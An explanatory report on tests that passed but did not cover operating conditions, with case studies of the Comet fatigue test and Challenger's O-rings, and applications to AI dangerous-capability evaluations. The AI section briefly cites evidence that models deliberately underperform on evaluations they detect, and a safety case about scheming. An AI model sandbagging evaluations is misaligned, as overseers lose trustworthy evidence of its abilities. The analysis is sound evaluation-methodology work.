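# Tests that seemed to rule out a hazard but did not cover the operating conditions

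## What it takes for a passed test to rule out a hazard

Engineers test a system to help them decide whether to put it into service. Aircraft makers pressurise and depressurise a fuselage thousands of times, drug companies run trials on volunteers, and software engineers feed a program long series of inputs and check the outputs. A careful team can run a demanding test, pass it honestly, and still be wrong about what happens afterwards, because the conditions of use differ from those of the test in a way nobody thought important. Engineers have met this problem in aircraft, rockets and nuclear power stations, and AI developers now face it when they test their models for dangerous abilities before release.

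### Hazards, tests and coverage

A hazard is a way a system could cause serious harm, such as a cabin bursting, a seal leaking hot gas, or a sea wall being too low to stop a wave. In this report, a test is any evidence people use to judge a hazard, including laboratory trials, past operation, and historical records. An engineer who calls a rocket safe because it has flown many times without loss is treating each flight as a test, and a planner who sets the height of a sea wall by the largest wave on record is treating each year as a test.

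An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, applies the same reasoning. It tabulates how many failure-free demands or operating hours existing software needs in order to qualify, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that these count only if the software, its environment and its mix of inputs stayed exactly the same throughout.

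Test conditions are the circumstances in which the evidence was gathered, including the loads, temperatures, period, users and tools. Operating conditions are the circumstances of actual use, including rare ones. Coverage is how far the test conditions include the operating conditions that affect the hazard. A brake test at noon covers braking at midnight, because daylight has no effect on friction, but it does not cover braking on ice. A conclusion about conditions outside the range of the evidence is an extrapolation. Engineers extrapolate all the time, often soundly, but they need a reason beyond the test result.

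### The argument behind a rule-out claim

A rule-out claim is the conclusion, drawn from a passed test, that a hazard is absent or acceptably unlikely in use. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The failure did not appear under the test conditions.
2. Had the failure been likely enough to matter under those conditions, the test would probably have shown it.
3. The operating conditions do not differ from the test conditions in any way that makes the failure more likely.

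Therefore the hazard is acceptably unlikely in use.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out similar requirements for tests of AI models: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent real use, and good behaviour that extends beyond the inputs tested. The first requirement belongs to premise 2 and the other two to premise 3.

No test reproduces real use exactly, but a test can still satisfy Premise 3 as long as none of the differences makes the failure more likely in service. There can be many differences, and the test can be much harsher than use.

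### How much a clean record shows

Premise 2 is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a system fails on each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent, so that one outcome has no bearing on the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were high, a clean record would be surprising. Statisticians commonly draw the line at the value of *p* that leaves a clean record only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

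*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For more than about 30 trials, this bound is close to 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons who report operations without complications. The bound is 1% after 300 trials without an event and 12% after 24.

| Trials, none failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
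|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 79% | 98% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | below 0.1% | 5.0% |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate. Twenty-four trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 11% and also with a rate of zero. The right-hand column shows that a short record is weak evidence against rare failures. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a better than even chance of completing 520 trials without a failure.

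Whether a bound on the failure rate is good enough depends on how often people will use the system. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 uses is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Critical systems therefore need very long tests. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and that a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as many. For flight-control software, the tests would be impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see the first failure.

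The formula also requires independent trials, which many tests don't have. AI test sets often contain families of prompts that vary the wording of a single template. Kaur estimates that prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between outcomes within a family, provide about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts.

### Why more trials do not help with premise 3

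The *p* in the formula is the failure rate under the test conditions, which can differ greatly from the failure rate in use. Imagine a pump that jams whenever sand gets into it. In 300 trials with clean water it never jams, so the upper bound is 1%. Another 29,700 trials with clean water would lower the bound to 0.01%, but the pump would still jam every time in a sandy river. Kaur makes the general point that if failures occur only in circumstances that the test almost never includes and real use almost always does, a test without failures places no upper limit on failures in use. Setting a limit requires a further assumption that links the test conditions to the conditions of use.

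Littlewood draws the same conclusion about software. A program's reliability can only mean its reliability in a particular environment, and in 2000 Littlewood knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict how reliable it would be in another.

Premise 3 needs support from sampling or theory, because the length of the record cannot supply it. If testers draw their cases in the same proportions as they will occur in real use, the test conditions match the operating conditions by design. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, require this for any prediction from test data. The theoretical support comes from engineers building a structure to withstand more stress than it will meet, and expecting it to be dependable under ordinary stress. Littlewood and Strigini accept that inference for many physical systems, but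 note that it requires smooth behaviour and an identifiable stress, and that software usually has neither. Even for a steel beam, the inference depends on how well the engineer knows which stress will break it.

Assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England took account of the difference between test and operating conditions. The station's reactor protection system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, which engineers tested intensively before the station received its licence. The tests did not reflect the demands that the system would meet in operation, so, as Littlewood recounts, the assessors could not derive a failure rate directly from them. After weighing the tests together with other evidence, the experts agreed to claim 1 failure in 1,000 demands instead of the 1 in 10,000 that the designers had originally needed. Statistical testing on realistic demands came after licensing.

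Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that once the number of trials is no longer the obstacle, other doubts take its place, such as whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the procedure that marks each output right or wrong.

### Errors that are not failures of coverage

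Disasters can follow a reassuring test for reasons unrelated to premise 3, and the remedies differ. If the test was too small, premise 2 is false and more trials of the same kind will help. If someone falsified the result, premise 1 is false and the organisation needs an audit, not a better test. If the test gave a clear warning and managers went ahead anyway, the test worked and there was no pass to rely on. If the test did not cover the operating conditions, premises 1 and 2 can still be true, and everyone involved can be honest and competent. In that case, repeating the test will produce the same clean result. Real accidents often combine these faults, so people may be tempted to blame the most shocking one for the whole accident.

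Research on language models, the AI systems that generate text, shows that the remedies are separate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why an evaluation can miss a failure that later appears in use: the real queries may differ in kind from the test queries, or there may be far more of them. Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. The paper's method addresses the difference in number by measuring how close each test query came to producing the bad output and extrapolating to larger volumes. When it used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it takes premise 3 for granted.

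### Rule-out claims about AI models

An AI model is a large neural network, trained on text and other data, that can answer questions, write programs or, with access to tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network. *FUSE* (2026) notes that whether a capability leads to harm also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filters on the output. When a model fails at the dangerous task, developers and others often infer that it probably cannot cause harm that way. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, identify this inference as a key premise of many safety arguments. For example, because Claude Sonnet 5 scored below Claude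 Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, on every automated evaluation, Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research.

Whether tests can rule out a hazard can affect which safeguards a developer needs. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported that, after further evaluations, the company believed Astra had reached the critical level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

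Researchers disagree about how much a negative result can support. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations set only lower bounds on what a model can do, because a success proves an ability but a failure may mean that the evaluators did not find the way to bring it out. Kaur replies to such sceptics that clean results do set upper bounds, like those in the table above. The two positions are compatible because Kaur's bounds limit how often one set of prompts, scored in one way, draws out harm, while Barnett and Thiergart are asking what anyone could do with the model by any method. A developer needs premise 3 to infer a limit on what users can achieve from a rate measured on one set of prompts.

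Nobody can check that premise without a description of the operating conditions, and developers do not always publish one. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued, based on evaluations using stand-in tasks, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers' intentions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the published argument did not specify whether "the model" included memory, tools and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

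### Five ways in which coverage fails

The tested object may differ from the one in use. Engineers ran the Comet airliner's fatigue test on a cabin that earlier tests had strengthened, so its endurance was a poor guide to how long the cabins in service would last. A developer makes a similar mistake by evaluating an AI model with restricted access and then connecting it to more powerful tools without reassessing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists this change among those that call for a fresh assessment.

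In other cases, the object tested is the same as the one in use, but it operates outside the tested range. No space shuttle had flown with its booster seals as cold as they were on the morning of Challenger's last launch.

A record can also be too short, as the historical record of tsunamis was at Fukushima Daiichi. This is partly a problem of small sample size, since an event that happens once in 1,000 years on average has about a 90% chance of not occurring in a given century. It is also a failure of coverage, because the operating conditions include rare events that are missing from the recorded period, however carefully that period is measured.

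Some tests fail to rule out a hazard because the testers don't try hard enough to produce it. An amateur's failure to pick a lock in an hour doesn't show that a burglar would fail, and an AI model that fails a dangerous task for an evaluator may succeed for a user with better tools and more patience.

Finally, the subject may behave differently because it is being tested. Metal parts cannot do this, but a driver can slow down for an examiner, and Kaur cites evidence that AI models can deliberately underperform on evaluations that they detect. Running the test for longer under the same conditions does not remove this difference, because the test itself causes it.

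## The Comet: a fatigue test on a cabin that earlier tests had strengthened

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service, began carrying passengers for British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. Early in 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people on board. The aircraft lost in January, G-ALYP, had made 1,290 pressurised flights. A few months earlier, de Havilland had pressurised a section of Comet cabin about 18,000 times before the skin failed, and had concluded that the cabin was safe with an ample margin.

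Lord Cohen, a judge, investigated both losses with three technical assessors. The Court found that G-ALYP's cabin had burst because of fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part on its own (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP*, 1955).

De Havilland made two mistakes about fatigue. The firm believed that a cabin able to hold twice its working pressure would not fail by fatigue in service. It later ran a fatigue test, but on a piece of cabin that it had already loaded to twice the working pressure.

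### The cabin and the rules

To carry a useful load over a useful distance, the Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, about double the height of other airliners of the time. At that height, the pressure inside the cabin was up to 8.25 pounds per square inch (lb/sq in) higher than the pressure outside. Engineers call this working pressure difference P. The Comet's P was about 50% greater than that of other airliners, and the structure holding it had to be as light as possible. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin once.

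British rules required a pressure cabin to show no permanent deformation at a "proof" pressure of 1⅓P (11 lb/sq in), and allowed the material to reach its breaking strength at a "design" pressure of 2P (16.5 lb/sq in). De Havilland exceeded both requirements. It designed the cabin for 2½P and tested two full-size sections to 2P: a front part 26 feet long, running from the nose nearly to the front spar of the wing, and a centre part 24 feet long.

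The firm wanted the extra strength partly because windows, doors and hatches had failed on earlier aircraft. It also expected this strength to protect against fatigue. So did other experts and the Air Registration Board, which drew up the airworthiness requirements and checked aircraft against them.

### Why a strong cabin can have a short life

Steady loads and repeated loads expose different weaknesses in a metal sheet. Under a steady load, ductile metal stretches where it is overstressed, and the metal around that point takes up more of the load, so the sheet breaks only when a much larger area has reached its limit. Under repeated loads, fatigue cracks start at single points, and the stress at each point largely determines how soon they appear. A cabin can therefore hold twice its working pressure and still have a few places where cracks will start early. Steel has a level of stress below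 which fatigue does no harm, but the Court's assessors noted that aluminium alloys, the type of metal used for the Comet's skin, generally have no such level.

De Havilland had calculated that the stress near the corners of the cabin windows, averaged over a width of two or three inches, was 28,000 lb/sq in. Since the alloy broke at about 65,000 lb/sq in, the firm was confident that the cabin would survive 2P, and it did. After the accidents, engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government research centre at Farnborough, fixed strain gauges close to a window corner and estimated that the stress at the very edge of the skin was 43,000 lb/sq in at working pressure. The assessors did not think the two figures inconsistent and warned against comparing them directly, because one is an average and the other a peak. Predicting fatigue, however, required the peak stress, which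 de Havilland had not tried to calculate, preferring to rely on tests.

The firm at first rejected the RAE's estimate because it misread the 2P test. It argued that if the stress at the corner was 43,000 at P, it should have been 86,000 at 2P, some 30% more than the alloy could bear, yet the test section had not broken. The assessors replied that the stress had never reached 86,000 because the metal at the corner had stretched. Survival at 2P therefore did not show that the stress at the corners was low.

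### The fatigue test of 1953

Engineers already knew that wings could fail by fatigue. Between 1949 and 1951, gusts broke the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early, and repeated-loading tests of wings became normal practice. Until the middle of 1952, nobody realised that pressure cabins might need the same tests. De Havilland heard of the problem through Robert Harper, its chief structural engineer, who sat on a committee dealing with military transports.

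Draft military requirements of October 1952 called for 10,000 applications of 1¼P. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 for civil aircraft. The number was meant to cover an aircraft's whole life, and the extra quarter of pressure allowed for "scatter", the variation in fatigue life between cabins built to the same drawings.

In July 1953 de Havilland began repeatedly pressurising the front test section. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the firm's target was 10,000 flights, or ten years. By September the section had withstood 18,000 applications of P. Then the skin failed at the corner of a window, where a small defect had started a crack. De Havilland had used P instead of the 1¼P that the Board had proposed a month before the test began, so the result included no allowance for scatter.

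The Court's report gives three different accounts of the loads applied to the section. According to one passage, before the fatigue test de Havilland had loaded it some 30 times to pressures between P and 2P, and 2,000 times to slightly more than P. Another passage gives the same 30 overloads and 18,000 applications of P, a total that probably combines the earlier 2,000 with 16,000 made in 1953. A third gives two applications of 2P and nearly twenty between P and 2P. These differences do not affect the main point, that the section had reached 2P before its fatigue test began.

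### Two losses and a tank

G-ALYP broke up near the island of Elba on 10 January 1954. BOAC stopped its Comet services, and a committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board looked for the cause. They thought fire was the most likely cause. They considered fatigue in the wing but had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin, and de Havilland's designers believed the 18,000 loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin's fatigue life. The airline made many modifications, none aimed at cabin fatigue, and resumed flights on 23 March. Sixteen days later G-ALYY was lost near Naples. The fatigue test had misled engineers both before the first accident and during the search for its cause.

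The RAE then put a complete Comet, G-ALYU, into a tank of water. Engineers also filled the cabin with water, then pumped in more to pressurise it. Water hardly compresses, so a failure would leave the cabin repairable, whereas air at the same pressure would have burst it with the force of a 500 lb bomb. Hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. About every 1,000 simulated flights, the engineers raised the pressure to 1⅓P. The cabin failed during one of these higher-pressure loadings, at the corner of an escape-hatch window, after about 3,060 pressurisations, counting those from its earlier flights.

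| Cabin | Highest pressure recorded | Loads | Pressurisations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front section | 2P | Pressure only | About 18,000 | Skin failed at a window corner |
| G-ALYU | 1⅓P | Service, then pressure and wing loads in the tank | About 3,060 | Failed at an escape-hatch corner |
| G-ALYP | 1⅓P | Service | 1,290 | Broke up near Elba |
| G-ALYY | 1⅓P | Service | 900 | Lost near Naples |

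The RAE acknowledged that its own test left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing, which add to fatigue. Percy Walker, the head of its structures department, suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might correspond to about 2,500 in the air.

The evidence of fatigue is weaker for G-ALYY than for G-ALYP. The Royal Navy and Italian fishermen recovered most of G-ALYP, including the piece of roof where the cabin first split, and experts found signs of fatigue at a bolt hole there. G-ALYY sank in much deeper water. The minister responsible told the House of Commons that the Court thought it "at least possible" that the cause was the same (Hansard, 1955).

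About two months before they were lost, both aircraft had passed a proof loading to 11 lb/sq in. G-ALYP flew only another 474 hours. Proof loading shows that a structure can bear a load on the day of the test, but a crack too short to break the cabin that day can keep growing. American agencies later considered pressure tests of this kind as a check on ageing airliners with cracks at their rivet holes. *Evaluation of the concept of pressure proof testing fuselage structures* reports that neither NASA nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported the idea.

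### How an overload lengthens fatigue life

Sir Arnold Hall, the director of the RAE, suggested to the Court that the earlier overloads might have made de Havilland's section more resistant to fatigue, which would explain why it had lasted so much longer than G-ALYU.

1. As the pressure rises towards 2P, the stress at a window corner reaches the level at which the metal stops being elastic. Beyond that level it stretches permanently. Most of the skin is under less stress and remains elastic.
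2. When the pressure falls, the elastic skin springs back to its original size. The patch at the corner is now slightly too large for the space it occupies, and the skin around it squeezes it. The corner is left in compression with no pressure in the cabin at all.
3. At the next pressurisation, the tension has to cancel this compression before it can begin to pull the metal apart. The corner reaches a much lower peak stress than it did when it was new.

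The permanent stretch is too small to see, so the overloaded cabin looks the same as a new one.

An idealised example shows the rough size of the effect. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) reproduces the specification for the skin alloy, which required it to withstand at least 20 tons per square inch, or about 45,000 lb/sq in, with almost no permanent stretch. Suppose that the metal is perfectly elastic up to 45,000 lb/sq in and then stretches without taking any more stress, and that the stress at P is 43,000 lb/sq in, as the RAE estimated.

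| Step | Calculation | Stress at the corner (lb/sq in) |
|---|---|---|
| New cabin at P | | 43,000 tension |
| First loading to 2P | 86,000 if elastic, but the metal yields | 45,000 tension |
| Pressure released | 45,000 − 86,000 | 41,000 compression |
| Next loading to P | −41,000 + 43,000 | 2,000 tension |

The stress still changes by 43,000 lb/sq in on every flight. In the new cabin it ranges from zero to 43,000 lb/sq in of tension, which pulls a crack open, but in the overloaded cabin nearly all of the range is in compression, which holds a crack shut. A fatigue test on the overloaded cabin is therefore poor evidence of how long a new one will last.

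Real metal, however, hardens as it stretches, and the compression can fade with use. The cracks in these cabins generally started at rivet and bolt holes, which raise the stress around them, rather than at the nearby edge of the skin, where the stress was highest.

By the same arithmetic, aircraft in service may also have gained a little from their own proof loadings. At 1⅓P the elastic stress would be about 57,000, which would leave about 12,000 of compression and reduce the next peak to about 31,000. In the Court's explanation, the metal is still elastic at that pressure, so the aircraft would have gained nothing. On either assumption, de Havilland's test section had gained far more than any Comet carrying passengers.

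Kobayashi and Terada, in *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea*, an entry in a Japanese database of engineering failures, explain the test cabin's long life in the same way. But they say de Havilland applied 2P after every 1,000 cycles during the fatigue test, whereas the Court said the overloads came before it. The RAE, not de Havilland, interrupted its cycles at such intervals, and it went only to 1⅓P.

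### Other differences from service

The 1953 section differed from a flying Comet in several more ways. It was an incomplete tube, so de Havilland had to close its open end with a stiff bulkhead, near the windows of most interest. Such a bulkhead changes how the skin around it stretches. The assessors could not say whether this had made the section stronger or weaker than a complete cabin, but they said it made any conclusion less reliable. The section also lacked some of its windows. An earlier series of tests on window panels had a similar fault, because the firm had mounted the panels on a stiff steel box.

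The front section also did not contain the part of the cabin that failed on G-ALYP. The first split ran through the corners of two small windows in the roof, above the front spar of the wing, and the section ended forward of that spar. The Court describes repeated loading of the front section only, but *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019) also lists 16,000 cycles on the centre section.

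De Havilland's test also left out the loads that reach the cabin from the wings. Later work at Farnborough gives some idea of how much this mattered. Atkinson and his co-authors took another Comet, G-ALYR, which had made 747 pressurised flights, and cycled its cabin between zero and P with no other loads. They saw the first crack after 5,248 cycles, counting the earlier flights. By the end of the test, at 11,319 cycles, they had found cracks at sixteen window and hatch corners.

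G-ALYR lasted about twice as long as G-ALYU, whose wings the RAE had loaded as well, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. Atkinson and colleagues cautioned that they had too little data for reliable analysis. Even so, they considered it established that the usual simplifications in a full-scale fatigue test are likely to overstate an aircraft's service life. They advised engineers to reproduce flying and landing loads as closely as they could, and to allow for whatever they had to leave out.

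They also found that inspection would have been a poor safeguard. By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about the smallest they usually noticed on bare metal at a place they were watching, roughly 90% of the time to failure had passed.

### How much the overloads explain

The Court said there could be no direct proof, but it had no doubt that the overloads were "at any rate a partial explanation" of the difference between the test section and G-ALYU. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study for engineers, goes further and attributes the section's 16,000 cycles "in large part" to the changed condition of the metal at the window corners. Withey's lecture says that the loading to 2P probably deformed any existing cracks and made them less damaging.

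Later experiments support the direction of the effect. *An evaluation of the pressure proof test concept for thin sheet 2024-T3* describes tests on flat panels of an aluminium alloy used in airliners, with cracks like those that form along a fuselage joint. Proof-tested panels lasted longer afterwards than the others because the overload left the cracks more tightly closed, which slowed their growth.

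The size of the effect on the Comet is harder to establish. The nearest comparison is G-ALYR, because engineers tested both it and de Havilland's 1953 front section with pressure loads alone. On G-ALYR, a crack at a centre window was about to spread uncontrollably at 6,042 cycles, and an escape hatch in the front of the cabin gave way at 11,246. De Havilland's section lasted 18,000 cycles, between 1.6 and 3 times as long. The overloads, the bulkhead or chance could each account for a difference of that size.

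Chance matters because supposedly identical structures can have very different fatigue lives. The Court put the range at 9 to 1 or more where stresses are high. G-ALYY, G-ALYP and G-ALYU, at 900, 1,290 and 3,060 pressurisations, fall within a range of little more than 3 to 1, so Walker was not surprised that all three could be examples of the same weakness. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, was less sure. If the average life was 3,000 flights, he thought it improbable that two aircraft would both fail at around 1,000, although he could suggest no other cause. Adding the 1953 section widens the range to 20 to 1. Scatter alone poorly explains so wide a gap, but one overloaded specimen is not enough to calculate how much of it the overloads produced.

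The test section's long life and the aircraft's early failure need separate explanations, and most later research concerns the early failure. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016), drawing on a 1987 study by the engineer Tom Swift, attributes the early cracking to three factors combined. Swift noted that the skin bent outwards as well as stretching, so the stress on its inner face was higher than the gauges on the outer face showed. At the probable origin of G-ALYP's failure, a gap in the supporting frame also concentrated stress at the nearest bolt. The hole for that bolt was countersunk, which left a knife edge in thin metal. These factors would have weakened the aircraft whatever de Havilland had done to its test section.

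Withey adds a manufacturing defect. Under a microscope, a replica of the fracture surface showed a flaw extending about 1.5 mm from the bolt hole. Withey then used the Paris law, a formula from 1963 that relates the growth of a crack in each cycle to its length and the stress on it:

d*a*/d*N* = *A*(Δ*K*)^5, where Δ*K* = Δσ√(π*a*)

Here *a* is the length of the crack, *N* the number of flights, Δσ the change in stress on each flight, and *A* a constant. Withey estimated *A* and the exponent of 5 from the cracks in the tank tests. If the crack starts at 1.5 mm and the cabin bursts when it reaches 165 mm, the formula gives a life of 1,272 flights, compared with the 1,290 that G-ALYP had made.

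The close match is partly luck, because the predicted life depends heavily on the size of the initial flaw. With the same constants and a flaw of 1 mm, the predicted life rises to about 2,300 flights. Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, had earlier estimated the flaw at only about 0.1 mm, which would give tens of thousands of flights in the later formula. The calculation shows only that a defect of a plausible size could explain the timing of the accident.

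G-ALYR offers some independent support. Atkinson's team found no fatigue cracks at its roof windows after 11,319 cycles, even after removing the reinforcing plates and examining the skin underneath, but G-ALYP split at a roof window after 1,290 flights. Something particular to G-ALYP, such as a flaw at the bolt hole, probably shortened its life, along with service loads that the tank test did not reproduce. The Court had already allowed for both kinds of cause. It blamed a general level of stress around the windows that was too high for a long life, given that small local faults were bound to exist.

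### De Havilland's defence and the new rule

Harper told the Court that he had known the overloads might lengthen the section's life, but had judged that the result so amply covered the flights the Comets had made, and would make in the immediate future, that de Havilland could safely accept it. In terms of the three-premise argument, he had noticed a difference between test and service that made failure more likely in service, and relied on the margin to cover it. The margin looked very large because the section had lasted more than 20 times as long as the most-flown Comet. But he had no measurement of how much life the overloads could add, and getting one would have required testing a second section that had never been overloaded.

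A rough calculation shows what such a section might have changed. It assumes the worst about scatter, that the test specimen is the strongest of its kind and the weakest aircraft will last a ninth as long. A test life of 18,000 cycles then implies that the weakest Comet would reach 2,000 flights, well above the maximum of 800 that any Comet had made by July 1953. That supports Harper's judgement about the immediate future, though not the target of 10,000 flights. Using G-ALYR's first crack at 5,248 cycles instead gives about 580 flights, fewer than some Comets had already made. The range of 9 to 1 comes from the Court's later analysis, not de Havilland's, so this is not a reconstruction of what Harper should have calculated. But a fresh specimen would have helped only if the firm had also allowed for scatter, because 5,248 cycles taken at face value would still have looked safe for several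 years.

The Court found Harper's conclusion reasonable given what was known at the time, and it did not attribute the accident to anyone's negligence. It also accepted that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice in relying on the 2P test. As the Court summarised its policy, the firm recognised that "every test is to some extent a compromise", and that engineers must therefore review the results in the light of calculation and experience. But there was very little experience of fatigue in pressure cabins to draw on, and de Havilland had chosen not to attempt the calculation that would have mattered most.

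Regulators began changing the rules before the inquiry ended. In November 1954 Sir Lionel Heald, appearing for the Crown, told the Court that the Air Registration Board would require tank tests of complete cabins. The Board also wanted at least two airframes of each new type, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. In February 1955 the government accepted all the Court's recommendations. When a member of Parliament asked whether future pressurised aircraft would have to pass a tank test like the one at Farnborough, the minister replied, according to Hansard, that "generally speaking the answer is 'Yes.'"

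According to the FAA, the revised British requirements of 1 July 1956 called for repeated loading of a complete pressure cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". Testing a complete cabin removes the need for an artificial bulkhead beside the windows, and using a cabin new to testing avoids the compression that earlier strength tests would have left at the window corners.

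## Challenger: seals never flown in such cold

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch from Florida on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by the former Secretary of State William Rogers, found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. De Havilland had drawn the wrong conclusion because its test cabin differed from the cabins in service, whereas this joint had much the same design as on earlier flights but was far colder. The commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to several conditions, including temperature.

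On the coldest of the 24 earlier shuttle flights, the booster joints were at 53°F (12°C). On Challenger's last flight, they were at roughly 30°F (−1°C). The Commission's table of flights gives 31°F, while its study of the failed joint gives 28°F, plus or minus 5, at the coldest point. According to an appendix to the Commission's report, these temperatures come from a thermal model rather than direct measurements. One of the model's inputs is the air temperature, which was 36°F at launch.

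### The joint and its two rings

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a steel tube, which technicians stacked at the launch site from four segments filled with solid fuel. Engineers called the three connections between the segments field joints. At each joint, the rim of the upper segment (the tang) slotted into a U-shaped rim on the segment below (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each 0.28 inches thick, ran around the booster in grooves in the clevis and pressed against the tang. The primary ring was supposed to hold the gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. Putty between the segments shielded the rubber from the burning fuel.

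The rings needed help from the gas to seal:

1. At ignition, the rising pressure pushes the putty towards the joint and compresses the air in front of it.
2. The compressed air gets behind the primary ring and forces it into the gap between tang and clevis.
3. The same pressure bends the tang and clevis apart. The gap at the primary ring grows by up to 0.029 inches, fastest at about 200 to 300 milliseconds after ignition, and stops growing at about 600.
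4. The ring therefore has to seal early, ideally within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds.

In 1977, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, pressurized a casing with water to one and a half times the working pressure and found that the gap opened. The company had expected pressure to close it. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol did not think the movement would cause significant problems. By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure. They reclassified the joint as one that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

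The Commission found that a compressed ring was five times more responsive in returning to its shape at 75°F than at 30°F. According to a chart shown at its hearings, cooling from 70°F to 20°F could also raise the rubber's hardness from 70 to 85 on the durometer scale. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared the difference to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

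Before ignition, the average gap between the failed joint's tang and clevis was probably only 0.004 inches, which squashed the ring against all three walls of its groove and left no space for gas to get behind it. A warm ring would have sprung back as the gap widened, but a cold one stayed flattened. The putty could also delay the pressure reaching the ring. In tests after the accident, putty that had stood in humid air delayed it by 0.53 seconds at 75°F and by 1.9 seconds at 20°F, by which time the gap would have been fully open.

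Engineers inspecting recovered boosters looked for erosion, where hot gas had worn away a ring's rubber, and blow-by, where gas had escaped past a ring before it sealed and left soot behind it. A narrow jet of gas through a hole in the putty can erode a ring that has already sealed, but a ring erodes much faster while gas is still flowing around it. Boisjoly described erosion during this flow as a race between the ring sealing and being destroyed. On Challenger, smoke came from the joint within 0.7 seconds of ignition, and a flame appeared there at about 58 seconds.

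### What each body of evidence covered

NASA and Thiokol had several kinds of evidence about the seals, and some of it came from temperatures below 53°F.

| Evidence | Temperature | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 24 earlier flights | Joints at 53 to 81°F | Any colder launch |
| 11 static firings, 1977 to 1985 | Joints at 40 to 84°F | Upright assembly and putty left as in flight |
| Bench tests of ring resilience, 1985 | 50, 75 and 100°F | Gas pressure and putty |
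| Two cold-gas tests | 30°F | A real joint and putty |

The coldest flight before the Challenger accident was mission 51-C, in January 1985. Field joints on both boosters were damaged, and for the first time hot gas had passed a primary ring in a field joint and heated the secondary ring. Thiokol told NASA that the cold had made this blow-by more likely, and described the weather before the launch as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. It said the next flight might behave the same way, but that the condition was acceptable. Challenger launched a year later in even colder weather.

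In a static firing, engineers clamp a complete motor to the ground and burn its fuel. The Commission's table lists firings at 40, 45 and 49°F with no damage to the field joints, but these were weak evidence about flight joints, even at the same temperatures. Thiokol assembled and fired the test motors on their sides, and before firing, technicians smoothed the putty because horizontal assembly had disturbed it. On flight boosters, they did not smooth the putty, and they tested each field joint for leaks by pumping air between the rings, which could blow holes in the putty and let jets of hot gas through at ignition.

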